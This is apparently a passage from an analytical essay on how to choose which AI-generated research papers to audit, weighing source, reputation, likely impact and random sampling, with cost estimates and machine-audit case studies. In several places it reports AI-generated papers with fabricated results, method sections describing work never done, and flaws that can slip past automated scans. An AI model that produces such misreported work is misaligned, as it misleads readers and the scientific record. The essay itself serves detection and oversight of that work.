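Choosing papers by both source and flags finds more than twice as many flawed papers as choosing at random, but it still misses 48, including all 20 from the better system.

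**Source.** Choosing by source works only while the rates stay the same. A new version of the better system could be much worse, and an organization that never audits that system's papers would not find out. Reputation causes a similar problem for human authors. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers with limited time, who ignore authors with poor reputations, trust those with excellent ones, and check only those in between. Suppose that using a wrong result does twice as much harm as using a right one does good. If checking costs a tenth of the value of a right result, readers check authors whose papers are right between 10 and 95 percent of the time. If it costs half, the range shrinks to 50 to 75 percent, and at two-thirds readers check nobody.

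Reputation also affects how people judge the same work. Kuhle cites an experiment in which 23 percent of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it listed only its Nobel laureate co-author, and 65 percent when it listed only a junior co-author. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) proposes extra checks for new submitters and those who submit unusually often. It also recommends monitoring automated triage for unequal treatment by field, language, institution and country, and letting people appeal to a human. Volume seems a fairer criterion than reputation, though a large collaboration may have good reasons to submit many papers at once.

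The scripts by Yang and colleagues cost nothing per paper. Besides looking for missing numbers, they check whether a number appears in the log that the paper cites for it, whether the code picks its best model by test score, and whether it defines functions that calculate a metric but never runs them. These checks are a good first step, but they miss the same kinds of flaws every time, and developers can learn to avoid triggering them, even unintentionally. For example, a scan for numbers typed into scripts would miss the invented paper's baseline of 81.2 if it were in a data file instead of the plotting script.

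Flags based on the manuscript alone are much weaker. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports an audit of 75 AI-generated papers that found scores on the wrong scale and method sections describing work that was never done. Evaluations of the papers' presentation could not detect these faults. Giving a model the code helps, but *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* (Udell, 2026) cites a test in which the best model found only 46.7 percent of 92 real mismatches between papers and code.

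**Likely impact.** An error in a paper that nobody reads does little harm, so it makes sense to audit influential papers first. Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, propose a priority score for matching claims with people who could check them:

priority ∝ fit × uncertainty × value × neglectedness × independence × marginal gain / expected cost

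Zong and Zhang offer a score for ranking claims to check as a starting point, and they haven't tested it. The score multiplies several terms. Fit is the checker's competence, and value is how much it matters whether the claim is true. Neglectedness is higher for claims that few people have checked, and independence is lower for checkers who share a laboratory, model or code with the authors. Marginal gain is what a check of a given depth would add, so a first reproduction may score higher than another summary. Because the terms are multiplied, a claim with an estimated value near zero ranks near the bottom, however doubtful it is.

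That is a serious weakness because value is very hard to judge at submission. Nobody has cited the paper yet or used its code, and experts disagree even about its quality. Tang and colleagues found that, among the 95 FARS papers with at least two reviews, reviewers gave identical ratings to only 28 percent, and their ratings differed by at least four points on a ten-point scale for 24 percent. They also cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which two committees disagreed about whether to accept 23 percent of papers. Predicting a paper's influence is probably even harder than judging its quality, especially if AI systems start building on papers that few people have read.

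Choosing the most promising papers may also mean auditing those with the fewest flaws. In the FARS reviews, reviewers reported integrity problems in 43.5 percent of the reviews that gave the lowest rating, compared with 2.0 percent of those that gave a 6. Part of this gap exists because reviewers usually lower the rating when they find a fabricated result. Even so, auditors who want to find many flaws may need to choose different papers from those who want to prevent the most harm.

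Impact is easier to judge within a single paper, because the abstract usually shows which claims matter most. FactReview ranks its experiments this way. You et al. suggest asking authors to name one primary claim and explain how to verify it. When choosing among papers, an organization may do better to check each one quickly at submission and audit it thoroughly once other researchers or AI systems start to rely on the result. The drawback is that some people will have used a flawed result before the audit.

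Some audits should stay random under any of these rules. In the example, reserving 20 of the 100 audits for random papers reduces the flawed papers found from 72 to 62. But about four of those 20 audits would reveal flaws that the triage had passed over, which suggests that about a fifth of the unselected papers are flawed. Twenty papers are too few for a precise estimate, but the results could be combined over several batches. Without random audits, the organization might wrongly assume that the papers it didn't select were sound.

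### Triage in actual use

Several organizations already use simple forms of triage. According to Kuhle, in October 2025 the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, after a surge of AI-generated submissions. This policy takes arXiv very little effort, but it shifts the work of checking papers to journals and conferences and excludes good papers that nobody has reviewed yet.

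Analemma, the developer of FARS, decided which papers to check by where they would appear. It published all 166 papers on its own site but submitted only a small subset to arXiv. Before submission, a person checked each paper in that subset for factual accuracy, valid citations, consistency with the code and logs, and safety-relevant claims. This policy directs human effort to the papers most likely to spread. Letting reviewers choose what to review can leave gaps. The volunteer reviewers chose their own papers, and 26 papers received no reviews.

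Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe statcheck, a program used in psychology that recalculates p-values, a common measure of statistical significance, from the other statistics in a paper. Its developers ran it on about 250,000 p-values and found at least one inconsistency in around half of the papers. Such a program takes little effort to run and can check every paper, but it tests only whether the reported numbers are consistent with each other, so it can miss invented ones.

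Udell reports that *Mathematical Programming Computation*, a journal about optimization software, assigns every paper two referees and a technical editor, who examines the software and data and judges whether the results seem reproducible. That is a good standard for a specialist journal, but checking every paper this way would be hard at a conference with 40,000 submissions.

None of these organizations selects papers at random, so they would have to learn about the flaws they miss in some other way.

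### Fifty audit packages for optimization papers

Udell's own project shows how much material a thorough machine audit can produce. Her team built audit packages for 50 papers on mathematical optimization, 25 each from *Mathematical Programming Computation* and *Mathematics of Operations Research*. For each paper, AI agents identified the claims, rebuilt the experiments from the text, ran the released code separately, and verified and reported the differences. The packages link claims to code, calculations and reruns so a person can inspect the evidence.

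The agents produced 1,105 candidate findings, about 22 per paper. In one, a paper reports a 2.5-fold speedup, but its released timing data give a 1.32-fold speedup. In another, the code divides by the wrong sample count, which makes every confidence interval 41 percent too wide. A third paper's files are missing all 48 runs for one comparison method, so nobody can rebuild the figure that uses them.

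These papers came from established journals, and the findings have not yet been confirmed as errors. Udell says the project hasn't established its precision, its detection rate or how common errors are, and that authors and experts will judge the findings next. In another audit she cites, experts confirmed 263 of 316 sampled findings, or 83 percent. At that rate, about 920 of the 1,105 findings would be real, but the two audits covered different papers and used different methods.

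Each audit takes about 40 minutes, so running all 50 one after another takes roughly 33 hours. Udell gives no price but says a journal would need a paid API subscription to a model and computing that scales with its volume. Judging the findings could easily take longer than producing them. If an expert needs ten minutes per finding, judging all 1,105 takes about 184 hours. At $50 an hour, that costs about $9,200, or $184 per paper.

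Udell recommends starting with the claims in a paper's abstract and conclusions, then choosing checks that could change those conclusions. Applying this rule to the audit's findings as well would save expert time, since a mislabeled axis deserves less attention than an invalid speedup.

Journal rules also affect who can run such audits. In Udell's survey of policies from August 2026, several optimization journals, including *Mathematical Programming Computation*, prohibited reviewers from giving confidential manuscripts to AI tools. A journal could avoid this problem by commissioning one audit itself, with the authors' consent, and sharing the results with all the reviewers.

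### What 400 papers would take

The following calculation is only an illustration because its figures come from other kinds of papers and checks. The human times come from a study by Yue and colleagues, in which students took 95.6 minutes to review a paper unaided and 24.8 minutes with a FactReview report. Only eight of the 36 papers were AI-generated, and the students were writing reviews, not auditing traces. The $14.40 is FactReview's average cost for the 14 papers on which it completed an experiment.

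| Share of 400 papers audited | Papers | Hours, unaided | Hours, with a report | Machine cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 | 637 | 165 | $5,760 |
| 50% | 200 | 319 | 83 | $2,880 |
| 25% | 100 | 159 | 41 | $1,440 |
| 10% | 40 | 64 | 17 | $576 |
| 5% | 20 | 32 | 8 | $288 |

Auditing the full batch, with a report for every paper, costs about $14,000, including $8,300 for the readers' time at $50 an hour. That is $35 per paper, or about 3 percent of the average cost of producing a FARS paper. ZeroPaper manuscripts cost $2 each, so auditing one would cost more than 17 times as much as writing it.

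Whether 165 hours is a lot depends on how fast the papers arrive. FARS would need about six weeks to produce 400 papers, so one person working 28 hours a week could keep up. Without assistance, the same work would take nearly three full-time people. But Novy-Marx and Velikov's method generated finance papers fast enough to produce 400 in less than 13 hours, and 13 people reading without a break could barely keep pace. Nobody could sustain that for long, although papers that share the same results would need fewer separate checks.

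The table leaves out some potentially large costs. Many AI-generated projects need more than an hour of computing to rerun, and a reader who has to open the code will take longer than 24.8 minutes. The price is also calculated as if an experiment finishes for every paper, but in FactReview's test one finished for only half of the papers with code.

### Can machine audits keep up?

You and colleagues argue that AI can expand the capacity for checking if it runs code and tests claims instead of imitating human reviews. They define verification pressure as:

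Λ = *R* × *C* / *B*

Λ is *RC*/*B*, where *R* is the number of claims that arrive in a given period, *C* is the effort needed to get decisive evidence about one claim, and *B* is the capacity available for checking. When Λ is above 1, only a fraction 1/Λ of the claims can be checked. If we count papers instead of claims and readers have 165 hours for the batch of 400, Λ is 3.9 without reports, and they can check 26 percent of the papers. With reports, Λ falls to 1 and they can check all of them.

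The case for machine audits is that they can lower *C* and raise *B* at the same time. An organization can run hundreds of audits in parallel, and the computing needed grows only in proportion to the number of papers. Kuhle's model supports this argument only if the attention needed to check a paper falls proportionally faster than the cost of writing one. Readers then check more kinds of authors again. If only writing gets cheaper, the share of papers that readers verify falls toward zero. FactReview's fourfold reduction in reading time would therefore keep up with a fourfold increase in papers, but with ten times as many papers, the same readers could check only a tenth of the 4,000.

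Zong and Zhang argue that people would still need to be involved even if AI became much better at checking, because scientific claims enter a shared record and people and institutions have to take responsibility for them. To do that, they must be able to understand and dispute the evidence. Udell would also leave judgments of significance, severity and novelty to people. Both arguments are partly about who should decide, so better detection rates alone would not settle them.

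It also makes technical sense to keep people involved, because many machine checks may share the same mistakes. Kuhle shows this problem in AI summaries that report the majority view of a research literature. If independent papers are right 80 percent of the time and more than 37.5 percent of all papers repeat one AI's answer, the summary is wrong whenever that AI is wrong, however many papers it covers. Similarly, running the same auditor on more papers adds coverage but doesn't correct the auditor's blind spots.

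Results so far favor using machines to gather audit evidence, and they support the view that human time limits how much of it can be judged. If each of the 400 papers produced 22 findings, as in Udell's project, and experts spent ten minutes on each finding, they would need about 1,470 hours, more than twice as long as reviewing every paper unaided. Judging only two findings about core claims per paper would take 133 hours, and unaided reviews of 20 random papers would add 32. With 4,000 papers, judging the core findings would take about 1,330 hours, while the random sample could stay the same size.
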